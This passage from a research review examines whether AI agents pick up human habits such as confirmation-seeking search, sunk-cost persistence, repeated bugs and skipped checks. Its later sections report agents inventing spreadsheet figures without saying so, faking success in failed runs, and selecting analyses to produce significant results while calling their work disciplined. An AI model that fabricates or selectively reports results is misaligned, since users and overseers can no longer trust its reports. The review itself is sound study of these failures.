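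Their experiment offers a better clue because it separates which documents an agent opens from what it concludes. Cloning a person's browsing mainly teaches an agent which link to click. In 200 runs where the wrong document came first, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the right one in 198, but still gave the wrong answer in 41 percent of those 198. A habit of clicking only the top link can't explain these errors, since Luna opened both documents. Nor can it explain most of the errors by MiniMax and GPT-5.6 Sol. Demonstrators' written answers might conceivably teach an agent to discount whatever it reads second, but their clicks wouldn't. The network's architecture might also cause this without any human example.

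Opus is the better candidate for an inherited clicking habit, because its errors occurred when it hadn't opened the right document. But Opus could equally have learned during reinforcement learning that one document is usually enough. There is no matched version of Opus trained without human browsing data, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

Careful demonstrators could also teach an agent to trust the top result, if the best result was usually at the top. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for websites rather than positions. Agents trained on pairs of better and worse choices, in which the better item came more often from a particular site, learned to prefer the site itself. Balancing the pairs could weaken an existing preference. These agents learned through preference training, but behavior cloning could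 similarly teach an agent to treat rank as a sign of quality.

Shuffling the search results while people record their demonstrations would help with both problems. A result's rank alone would no longer predict careful choices, and if people still clicked the top result more often than the others, the excess would measure their own bias. Researchers could train one agent on these recordings and a matched agent on recordings made with the usual order, then give both the Stellenbrook test.

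## Searching for evidence that confirms a guess

An observer can't tell whether a search favors a guess without knowing the guess, so psychologists asked people to write their guesses down. Researchers have since given language models the same task, and one team trained models on examples of better ways to test a guess. That experiment comes closer than most to showing that models pick up habits from demonstrations, although other models produced the demonstrations.

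### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule, and asked them to discover it. The students proposed other sets of three numbers and wrote down a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

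The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but most students first guessed a narrower rule. A student who guesses "increasing by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear that the triple fits. Every other triple that follows the guess will also fit, because all of them are in increasing order. The student can discover the mistake only by trying a triple that increases but breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 10.

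Wason compared each written reason with its own triple and all the later ones, and divided the number of mismatches by the number of matches. The six students whose first announcement was correct had an average ratio of 1.79. The 22 whose first announcement was wrong averaged 0.24, and 15 of them never proposed a triple that contradicted their reasons. (The remaining student announced nothing.)

The successful students also tried more triples before announcing a rule, an average of 8.0 compared with 3.7 for the others. Some of the others may have been satisficing, stopping at the first rule that survived a few easy tests. Satisficing is hard to separate from seeking confirmation here, because someone who stops after three triples has had little chance to try one that could disprove their guess.

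In more than half of the cases where students heard that their rule was wrong, their next triple still fitted it. One student announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two, tried three more triples of that kind, and then announced the same rule in different words, saying that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third.

### When a confirming test is a good test

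Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of this behavior reflects a positive test strategy rather than a bias toward confirmation. People using this strategy check cases that should get a yes if their guess is right. Such checks can sometimes refute a wrong guess, but they almost never could with the rule Wason chose.

Their example is a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the best way to advertise. If any visual medium would in fact work, running more television commercials will never expose the mistake, because they will all succeed. The manufacturer has to try something it expects to fail, such as a magazine ad. But if only prime-time television works, magazine ads will fail as expected, and the manufacturer can discover the mistake only by running television commercials and finding that the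 afternoon ones don't sell anything.

A tester usually doesn't know which of these situations applies, so Klayman and Ha work out which kind of test is more likely to refute a wrong guess. Let p be the share of all cases that have some property, and suppose the guess picks out about the same share. Let z₊ be the chance that a case the guess includes lacks the property, and z₋ the chance that a case it excludes has it. Then

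z₊ / z₋ = (1 − p) / p

When a guess picks out as many cases as actually have the property, it wrongly includes as many as it wrongly leaves out. If the property is rare, the wrongly excluded cases are harder to find because they are scattered through a much larger group. Suppose 10 of 1,000 suppliers use a banned chemical, and an agent's rule picks out 10 suppliers, five of them wrongly. Checking a supplier the rule picks out (a positive test) exposes the error half the time. Checking one of the others exposes it in 5 cases out of 990, so the positive test is 99 times as likely to do so.

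Wason's task violates the assumption about size, because about a sixth of all triples are in increasing order but only a tiny share increase by two.

A positive test is also less informative when it is a web search. Wason gave a truthful yes or no, but a search engine returns pages that match the words in the query. Someone who searches for the benefits of caffeine will find pages about benefits even if the risks are greater.

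### How a belief gets into a query

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied this problem in 21 experiments with 9,906 people. In one of them, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged whether each term leaned toward one side. The share that did ranged from 9 percent for crime rates to 34 percent for coronavirus. The lean matched the person's belief more often than chance would predict, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24.

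Another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, but still accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in how the search terms leaned. Most of the confirmation-seeking was apparently unintentional, since only 8 percent of these people said they had chosen their term to confirm what they believed, and excluding them barely changed the result.

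One-sided search terms often had a substantial effect on people's beliefs. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups' beliefs then differed on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a follow-up, 251 people saw the same search results for different terms about caffeine, and their beliefs didn't differ. The earlier differences therefore came from the pages people saw, not the wording of the terms.

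In another study, people who saw only the benefits of a food rated their search results just as useful and relevant as people who saw only the risks did. A demonstrator who searched this narrowly would have had little reason to notice that the results were one-sided and search again.

It is less clear what a clone would learn from such recordings, because the demonstrators' queries depend on beliefs that the recordings don't show. If some demonstrators think coffee is healthy and others think it is harmful, the clone will learn to write both kinds of query, regardless of its own guess. To learn to match queries to beliefs, it needs some sign of the demonstrator's belief, such as the wording of the question or written reasoning added to the recording. WebGPT's contractors also answered strangers' questions, so they may have had weaker opinions than people researching their own questions.

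Nakano and colleagues ran a small test of whether a question's wording influenced WebGPT. They took 10 conspiracy theories and 10 common misconceptions and wrote a skeptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the tongue map, one of the misconceptions, the affirming question was "Which part of the tongue detects sweetness?" Three WebGPT models of different sizes answered all 60 questions. The researchers marked an answer inaccurate if they couldn't easily verify more than about a quarter of its main claims.

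Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. All three models refuted the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and question wording had no clear effect on this.

Even with a larger sample, the test would have revealed little about confirmation-seeking search. Some affirming questions may be harder to answer accurately because they ask for a detail that doesn't exist, such as how many carrots a person should eat to see in the dark. The test also scored the models' answers rather than their queries, and it didn't include a model trained without the demonstrations.

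### Hidden rules for language models

The best evidence about how language models test their own guesses comes from *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026), which adapts Wason's task. A model sees a triple of numbers that fits a hidden rule. In each of up to 45 rounds, it states its guess at the rule, proposes a triple and learns whether that triple fits. The starting triple −9, 55, −71, for example, fits four different rules in the test set: all the numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one number is a multiple of three. The test set has four groups of four rules, with five starting triples per group, for a total of 80 episodes.

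Another language model turned each guess into a short program that checked whether the next triple fitted it. As in Wason's study, the ratio is the number of tests that contradicted the current guess divided by the number that fitted it. Jhaveri and colleagues ran eight models, three of them both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. The table shows some of the 11 resulting combinations.

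| Model | Rules found without thinking | Ratio | Rules found with thinking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | not run | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not run | | 73% | 0.66 |

Every model ran more tests that fitted its guess than tests that contradicted it. GPT-4o did especially badly, finding only rules it had guessed before running any tests. Up to 45 rounds of testing never led it to another correct rule.

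These ratios are close to those of Wason's unsuccessful students, but the comparison is loose. Wason averaged individual people's ratios, while Jhaveri and colleagues pooled the tests from all episodes. They also made the models state a guess before every test, and these guesses weren't entirely stable. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B to state its guess again at the same point in the conversation, the new guess agreed with the original about 82 percent of the time.

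Within each mode, runs with a higher ratio tended to find more rules. But thinking raised the success of all three Qwen models while cutting their ratios by more than half, so more frequent testing against their guesses can't explain the improvement. Thinking also didn't improve the larger models' first guesses. Qwen3-32B's first guess was right in 23 percent of episodes without thinking and 15 percent with it. Testing then led it to the rule in another 10 percent of episodes without thinking and another 26 percent with it. With thinking, the model evidently learned more from its tests, even though fewer of them contradicted its guess.

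Klayman and Ha's argument may explain part of this. Some of the hidden rules are narrow, such as "all the numbers end in 1". If a model guesses "all negative" and tries −2, −4, −6, its test fits the guess, but the answer will refute it at once. The ratio counts this useful test as a sign of confirmation bias. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection but keep Wason's measure because most of their rules are broad.

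They also tried two prompts psychologists had developed to help people with the task. In the first, the model must pick a feature of the example triple, think of a triple with the opposite feature, and test it. In the second, two invented labels, DAX and MED, replace "yes" and "no", and the model must find the rule for each. An earlier experiment had found that people given these labels solved the task more often, even though they tested triples that went against their guesses less often than usual. These people treated the labels as two separate rules and tested triples they expected to fit each one.

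In thinking mode, the prompts raised the average share of rules that models found from 42 to 56 percent. With the opposites prompt, Qwen3-32B's share rose from 41 to 61 percent and its ratio from 0.14 to 0.54. QwQ-32B improved from 50 to 59 percent with almost no change in its ratio, so the prompt must have helped it in some other way. With thinking off, the opposites prompt raised success by about 6 points and the DAX prompt lowered it by about 6.

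### Training a model on another model's tests

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to train the models in the better habit so that they wouldn't need the prompt. A teacher model played 1,600 episodes with rules that didn't appear in the test set. Each episode had 45 tests, which produced 72,000 examples in total. Each example consisted of the conversation so far and the teacher's next test, including its reasoning. The student model learned to reproduce that test through behavior cloning.

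Two features of the design make the result more informative. The student trained only on the teacher's tests, not its guesses, so the examples taught it how to investigate rather than how to name rules. The teacher saw the opposites prompt but the student saw the ordinary one instead, so to match the teacher, the student had to test opposites without being asked.

| Student | Teacher | Rules found | Ratio |
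|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, with the opposites prompt | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with the ordinary prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with the opposites prompt | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, with the opposites prompt | 64% | 0.33 |

All three students whose teachers used the opposites prompt had clearly higher ratios than before. Their increases were about half to four-fifths as large as those the prompt had produced in their teachers.

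The two small students that learned from Qwen3-32B come close to meeting this report's test for inheritance. They started as the same model and learned from the same teacher on the same tasks, but only one learned from demonstrations in which the teacher had been told to test opposites. That student found 59 percent of the rules and had a ratio of 0.38, compared with 44 percent and 0.22 for the other. The second student still found about twice as many rules as the untrained model, although the change in its ratio could be due to chance. Some of the benefit of a more capable teacher therefore did not come from disconfirming tests.

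Jhaveri and colleagues compared each student with the untrained model, but not the two students with each other. The two students differ by 12 episodes out of 80. The opposites prompt also made the teacher write about 40 percent more text per turn, so the student may have learned to reason longer as well as to test differently.

In the experiment, the student learned a good habit from the teacher. A bad one would presumably spread in the same way, but the results don't show this. The teacher with the ordinary prompt had a ratio of 0.14 and its student already had one of 0.15, so there was no extra confirmation-seeking for the student to pick up. The examples also included the teacher's reasoning, whereas a recording of a person contains only actions. A student that saw only the triples would have had to infer the strategy behind them, and might have learned much less.

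To see whether the habit carried over to other tasks, Jhaveri and colleagues used a puzzle that psychologists invented for children. Some objects, called blickets, turn on a machine when someone places them on it. The model has to identify the blickets and the rule, which might require all of them, any of them or exactly one. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 77 percent of 192 puzzles, up from 57 percent before training, and its ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. The same model without this training solved 86 percent when given a version of the opposites prompt written for the puzzle. None of the small students improved by more than 6 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

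In mathematics the pattern was reversed. The models attempted competition problems and had up to five more tries after learning that an answer was wrong. Qwen3-8B's final score rose from 33 to 60 percent on the AIME 2025 competition and from 30 to 40 percent on a harder set called Beyond AIME. The larger model improved by 7 and 2 points, perhaps because it had less room to improve, and these gains were too small to rule out chance.

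The mathematics result is weaker evidence for a general testing habit. A model that is told its answer is wrong doesn't have to look for evidence against it. Practice with long conversations full of feedback might also make a model better at trying again, whatever strategy its teacher used. Jhaveri and colleagues could have checked this by giving the same problems to the student of the ordinary teacher, but they tested only the students that had learned from opposites.

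### A wrong suggestion from the user

Xiao and Yu test searching through documents, which none of these puzzles involves, with the same kind of fictional world they used to test the order of search results. In one world, the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents, presented as firsthand records from the time, name Dagny Vantiel. Three later ones name Maren Corvane. In one version, the user only asks the question. In another, the user adds that they believe the answer is Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check.

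The agent has eight tool calls. The table shows how much the wrong suggestion lowered accuracy in about 200 worlds per model, and how much less often the agent opened at least one document supporting the right answer. The last column covers only runs in which the agent received the suggestion and opened such a document.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Drop in finding the right evidence | Drop in opening it | Suggested answer given after opening it |
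|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

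The suggestion had no detectable effect on the accuracy of Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Xiao and Yu left out Claude Fable 5 because too many of its responses were missing.

The two GPT models mostly went wrong when writing their queries. Luna's searches returned a document supporting the right answer in 76 percent of runs without the suggestion, but in only 21 percent with it. The share of its queries containing the suggested name rose from 14 to 79 percent. Qwen3-Next usually found the right evidence but often didn't open it. MiniMax usually opened it, but still named Corvane or an equivalent wrong candidate in almost half of those runs. It also did this in 23 percent of comparable runs without a suggestion, so the user's guess didn't cause all of these errors.

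In the experiment on document order, Sol often gave the wrong answer even after opening the right document. It never did so in 66 runs of this experiment. The documents about the tables give the agent a reason to prefer one name, because firsthand records are better evidence than later attributions. The difference supports the view that the earlier experiment mostly measured how agents break ties.

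Luna and Sol may have been copying a name from the question rather than trying to confirm a guess. People often do this when they search, and an agent could learn the habit from recordings of them. The habit is usually harmless, but it produces one-sided results when the name in the question is wrong. The search tool matches keywords, so a query that contains "Maren Corvane" brings up documents about Corvane. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't distinguish this copying from a preference for supporting evidence.

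Another possible explanation is that the agents defer to the user. A user's guess is often good evidence, and correct suggestions raised accuracy by between 2 and 30.5 points. An agent may also go along with the user because human raters rewarded agreement during its training. When Xiao and Yu asked the agents to state their own guess before searching, accuracy changed much less, and the only clear change was an improvement for GLM-5. If the agents were mainly protecting a guess, their own guesses should have lowered accuracy about as much as the user's wrong ones did. But an agent can hardly have a real opinion about who wrote a fictional set of tables, so the comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right.

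Xiao and Yu then told some of the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. Sol recovered 40 of the 42 points it had lost, and Luna recovered 30. GLM-5 also gained 30 points, although it opened hardly any more of the right documents, so the instruction probably changed how it weighed what it read. MiniMax opened more of the right documents but became 10.5 points less accurate. These tests were exploratory, but they suggest that it is risky to measure confirmation bias only by counting the sources an agent opens.

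### Staying on a dead-end path

An agent can also stick with a guess because it has already put work into it. In people, continuing with a failing plan because of the effort already spent is called the sunk-cost effect. Xiao and Yu tested for something similar with questions that take four documents to answer. One asks which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The right path leads through the curator, Dagny Hollman, to Cobalt Laboratories, while another leads through the organizing committee to an unrelated company.

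Before the agent started, Xiao and Yu filled its history with ten searches along the wrong path, written as if the agent had made them. Comparison runs began with ten irrelevant searches of nearly the same total length, or with no history. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own. They counted it as switching if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the right path.

With no history, all nine models tested switched every time. Qwen3-Next switched in 87 percent of runs after irrelevant searches but in only 23.5 percent after dead-end ones, so most of the drop came from the dead ends and the rest from the long history. The effect was much smaller in seven other models, between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, and absent in MiniMax.

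Psychologists have linked the sunk-cost effect in people to feeling responsible for the original decision. In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu looked for this in agents by presenting the same work either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant, and found no detectable difference in switching for any model. The agents may simply have been continuing the pattern in front of them.

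Agents whose own searches led them to a dead end often had no chance to switch. In another version, the search tool returned results that led toward the wrong path for the first five searches, then worked normally. Qwen3-Next reached a normal search in only 25 of 200 runs, but it switched in 24 of those. In most of the other runs, it stopped searching before the tool returned to normal, which is closer to satisficing than to persistence.

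An agent trained on recordings that keep people's mistakes, as AgentNet's do, might leave a wrong path more readily than one trained only on flawless recordings.

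## Shortcuts in coding and data analysis

A language model learns to program largely from finished code, which is a very incomplete demonstration of how programmers work. A public repository contains a program and usually its commit history, a list of saved changes with a short note on each. It shows the line a programmer settled on, but not whether or how often they ran it. A recording of someone browsing shows more of the process because it includes the pages they opened along the way.

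### What finished code leaves out

Repositories do record some careful habits. Many projects include tests, and a commit that fixes a bug shows both the faulty line and its correction. But the commit history doesn't show what documentation the programmer read or how they tracked down the bug, which is often the hardest part of debugging. A model can therefore learn from repositories how to write tests without learning when to run them.

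People who prepare training data sometimes remove even these traces. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, built a training set of 4.4 million Python functions from public code. They dropped functions with "test" in the name to focus the model on production code, and deleted inline comments, partly to make the model's output easier to score. Both choices suited their experiment, but a model trained only on this data would learn from code with almost no sign that programmers check their work.

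Recordings of developers at work would fill some of the gaps. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded the screens, clicks and keystrokes of 48 hired workers on 16 tasks in programming, data analysis, writing and design. The recordings captured steps that the files workers handed in would not show. Proficient workers often checked their work midway, for example by opening an image file to see if it was valid, and they went back to the instructions, especially during long tasks.

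### Repeating people's bugs

The early evidence that models reproduce human coding faults comes from one-line bugs. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, collected 16,899 that programmers had made and later fixed in public Java projects. They gave models the code before each bug and let them continue. The largest version of Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, wrote the original bug in 4,452 cases and the fix in 2,267. In the other 10,180 it wrote something else, which was nearly always wrong in the sample they checked by hand.

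Every case in these figures came from a place where a person had already made a mistake, so they don't show that Codex generally wrote two bugs for every correct line. Such places are harder for models too. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 completed 12 percent of historically buggy lines correctly, compared with 30 percent of ordinary ones.

A model could repeat a bug because it saw that bug in training, or because the surrounding code misleads it as it misled the programmer. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the programmer wrote p1 instead of the correct object, p2, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. The programmer may have copied a similar line and forgotten to change it. A model that predicts text is prone to the same slip, even if it hasn't seen the program before.

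In Jesse and colleagues' data, the bugs that Codex reproduced had taken programmers a median of 265 commits to fix, compared with 106 for the bugs where it wrote the fix instead. This difference fits both explanations. Long-lived bugs have more time to spread into copies of a project, and so into training data. They may also last longer because they are harder for both people and models to spot. Programmers had fixed all of the bugs by February 2019, before Codex's training data was collected, so Codex could have learned them only from old versions or copies.

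Adding a comment above the line helped. With a comment generated automatically from the correct code, Codex produced 5,149 fixes and 5,329 bugs. That comment may have revealed part of the fix, but a comment based on the buggy code also cut the ratio of bugs to fixes, from about 2.0 to 1.6. Jesse and colleagues suspect that a comment leads the model to imitate more reliable, well-documented code. If so, Codex had learned both careful and careless styles, and the context determined which one it produced. The smaller models mostly did worse with comments based on buggy code.

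Coding assistants can also reproduce programmers' security flaws. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare and Nagappan, 2022) tested Copilot, an assistant built on Codex, in situations where programmers had introduced a vulnerability. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code about 33 percent of the time and the fixed code 25 percent of the time.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, newer models still repeated old bugs. On average, 44 percent of the bugs that seven models wrote were identical to the historical one, and for GPT-4o the share was 83 percent. A stronger model may have a higher share because it makes fewer mistakes of its own, leaving mainly the ones that people also made. Guo and colleagues note that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, performed well but were too slow for autocompletion. Current agents can also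 run their code and read the error messages, so a test of single lines that are never run is weak evidence of the quality of their finished work.

### Cleaning the training data

Improta and colleagues' experiment ties faults to training data much more directly. They trained one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on all 4.4 million functions, 4.98 percent of which an automatic checker had flagged for security flaws and other poor practices. They trained a second copy on the same data without the flagged functions and those with syntax errors. Both copies then wrote the same 551,641 functions from short descriptions. The checker flagged 5.85 percent of the first copy's functions and 2.16 percent of the second's, while the correctness of their code was similar.

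This is close to a proper test of inheritance because the two copies used the same pretrained model, the same tasks and almost the same data. The same checker selected the functions to remove and scored the output, so the result covers only faults that the checker can detect. The second copy still wrote thousands of flagged functions although its new training data contained none, and pretraining is the obvious source of these.

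*Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) reports the same effect for code smells, which are signs of poor design rather than errors. Three models trained on a cleaned dataset produced 61 to 83 percent fewer smells than the same models trained on the original version. Training on the original version had made the models roughly 5 to 22 percent worse than before.

Some faults in a model's code aren't copied from people. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) attributes about a fifth of the faulty samples it examined to misreading the request. One model wrote an if-else statement that did the same thing in both branches. People misread requests too, but a model can do so without learning it from human examples.

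Copying careless code is also different from failing to check one's work. A model might learn insecure code from GitHub and still test everything it writes, or it might write tidy code and never run it. The experiments with cleaned data measured only the code, so evidence about checking has to come from observing agents as they do tasks.

### How agents work at a computer

Agents appear to work much as people do. Wang and colleagues compared their 48 human recordings with 64 trajectories from four agents, using a language model to divide each recording and trajectory into steps and describe the steps. People and agents shared 83 percent of the steps and almost always did them in the same order.

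The resemblance is weaker in the details. Agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while people used visual tools such as Excel and PowerPoint. In a finer-grained comparison, agents' steps matched 35 percent of the steps of people who used programs, but only 7 percent of the steps of people who didn't. Differences can also be hard to see in the descriptions, because some of them restated the user's instruction even where the agent had done something else.

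If agents had learned their working style mainly from recordings like AgentNet's, in which people mostly click, they should click much more. Writing a program for everything looks more like a habit learned from code. The habit comes from people, but most office workers don't share it. It often isn't a shortcut either, since a program can process thousands of rows more reliably than a person can by hand.

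To study how agents go wrong, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, analyzed 1,794 runs by agents using a command line, which takes typed instructions. The agents combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three sets of tools. The 1,184 failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, but the decisive mistake came at a median of step 7. Half of these failed runs were beyond recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive mistake and the point of no return was only one step.

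| Cause of the decisive mistake | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tools | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Carrying out a reasonable plan badly | 8.8% |
| Obstacle in the computing environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading output | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
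| Other | 0.6% |

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the right folder failed without an error message. The agent continued as if it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong place. The mistake surfaced at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and got an error because the folder was not a repository. Printing the current folder's name would have exposed the problem immediately.

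Finished code could plausibly teach this habit. A saved script often moves into a folder and starts work without checking that the move succeeded, because its author had already tried it. An agent that imitates the script skips the check without having tried the move, much like the robots whose operators already knew where the block was. Misusing available information was the largest category of mistakes for all 21 combinations of model and tools, so the cause is probably not specific to one company's training. But nobody has compared matched agents trained on scripts and on full recordings, and people also act on untested assumptions at a command line.

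Agents can debug, and in 71 percent of successful runs they corrected at least one error. When a warning sign appeared while the run was still recoverable, agents responded to it 92 percent of the time in successful runs and 37 percent of the time in failed ones. The annotators knew how each run had ended, which may have made early mistakes look more decisive than they were. A separate model that read unfinished runs without knowing the outcome detected at most 29 percent of the failures that had already become unrecoverable.

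### Making up the result

Some shortcuts are hard to trace to demonstrations because the demonstrators had little reason to take them. Wang and colleagues gave agents pictures of bills and asked for the figures in a spreadsheet, a task that was trivial for the human workers. One agent couldn't read the pictures, so it invented plausible numbers and delivered the file without mentioning the problem. Another agent struggled to extract numbers from company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for other copies.

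Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26 percent of failed runs. In 84 percent of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no return, so it was mostly a response to failure rather than its cause. Demonstrations by competent workers doing tasks within their ability would give an agent few examples of fabrication to copy, although people do sometimes invent data and a finished spreadsheet wouldn't reveal it. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards an agent for producing any output at all, which would put fabrication in the same category as gaming tests under RL.

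A demonstration even removed the habit in the bill task. When the researchers described the human workflow in the agent's instructions, the agent looked at the bills one by one, extracted the figures and completed the task correctly. This is a single example, and describing the workflow didn't help on another task, where the agent probably already had the right procedure but couldn't navigate the files.

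### Choosing the analysis that works

In data analysis, the best-known human shortcut is to try several analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. A result is usually called significant if its p-value is at most 0.05, which means that if there were no real effect, a result at least as strong would appear no more than 5 percent of the time. Someone who tests 18 unrelated outcomes with no real effects has a 60 percent chance of finding at least one significant result, because 1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 0.60.

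Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles. Among those that used statistics, fewer than 2 percent reported only null findings in their abstracts, and more than 90 percent highlighted significant ones. These figures don't measure how often researchers searched for a favorable analysis, because journals may also reject null results and researchers may not submit them.

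In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested agents on data from a simulated employment program in which every effect was zero. The data covered 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The researchers asked the agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 percent of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna 98 percent. Picking the best of 18 independent outcomes would produce a significant result 60 percent of the time. Reaching 98 percent would take about 76 independent tests, so Luna probably also searched subgroups or other variations.

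To measure the selection, Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and ran it again on random subsets of the data. In some subsets the original analysis looked at least as significant as before, and in others it didn't. They then corrected the p-value:

p_corrected = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

Here a₁ is the share of favorable subsets in which the agent chose the same analysis again, and a₀ is the same share for unfavorable subsets. If the two are equal, the p-value doesn't change. For Luna they were 10.1 and 0.3 percent, so it almost never chose the same analysis again when the result looked weaker. After correction, 5 percent of its findings were significant, about what chance would produce.

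Luna did this even while describing its work as disciplined. In a separate test with real survey data, a user at a pro-immigration think tank wanted a compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. The agent ran the same regression on six outcomes, called this a "breadth check", and denied that the results were steering its decisions. It then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". It chose that analysis again in 79 of 500 favorable subsets and 32 of 500 unfavorable ones, which raised its p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The finding was still significant. The agent was selecting for a clear result, even though a pro-immigration group would not have hoped for this one.

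The wording of a request strongly affects whether agents comply. According to a software description on PyPI, a library of Python packages, Asher and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex refused an explicit request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. A more polite request can succeed. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, with 20 runs for each set of instructions. They compared the runs with the work of human research teams who had analyzed the same data.

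When the instructions told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis, Claude Code's supporting verdicts rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, though its estimates barely changed. Codex's supporting verdicts rose only from 3 to 5. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change to leaving out the rule for deciding what would count as support. That can't be the whole explanation, because only three more runs omitted the rule than before, and at least six of the eight runs that stated one still ended in support. Claude Code seems mostly to have stopped applying its rules, since the number of conclusions that quoted one fell from ten to two.

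*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that when agents were similarly encouraged to search for a matching result, accuracy on findings that could not be reproduced fell to 70 percent for Claude Code and 60 percent for Codex.

Merely stating a belief had no such effect. Human teams with anti-immigration views reported slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams, averaging −0.013 standard deviations versus −0.001. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents they held such views, the agents' averages stayed between −0.007 and −0.008. The human difference is small and could have other causes, since nobody assigned the researchers their opinions. Still, the agents didn't reproduce it, and they didn't shift toward the methods that anti-immigration researchers favored.

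Published papers show the analyses researchers kept but not the ones they abandoned, so they could teach an agent to select results, much as finished code could teach it to skip checks. But no experiment has compared matched agents trained with and without selectively reported papers, and a request for a "compelling" finding may be enough to explain why an agent searches for one. The habit also varies too much to be simply copied from the literature. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an anti-immigration persona, 13 of 18 runs found a significant negative effect. With a pro-immigration persona, 9 of 19 found a significant positive effect. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no run produced a significant result that matched its persona. The newer models presumably learned from much the same published research, so the change more likely came from later training.

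## Whether the habits come from demonstrations or from pretraining

If an agent opens the top link without reading the others, it may have learned the habit from demonstrations. Or it may have picked up the habit in pretraining, from the work of millions of people, and learned only how to use a browser from the demonstrations. To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary the pretrained model and the training examples independently. Nobody seems to have done this with recordings of tool use, but Itzhak and colleagues did it with written answers.

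### Two models and two datasets

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on requests paired with good answers. The model learns to predict the answers, much as a model trained on demonstrations learns to predict the demonstrator's actions, so instruction tuning is a reasonable stand-in for training on demonstrations. Itzhak and colleagues began with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction data that their developers had used. OLMo-7B's data was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5-11B's was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks.

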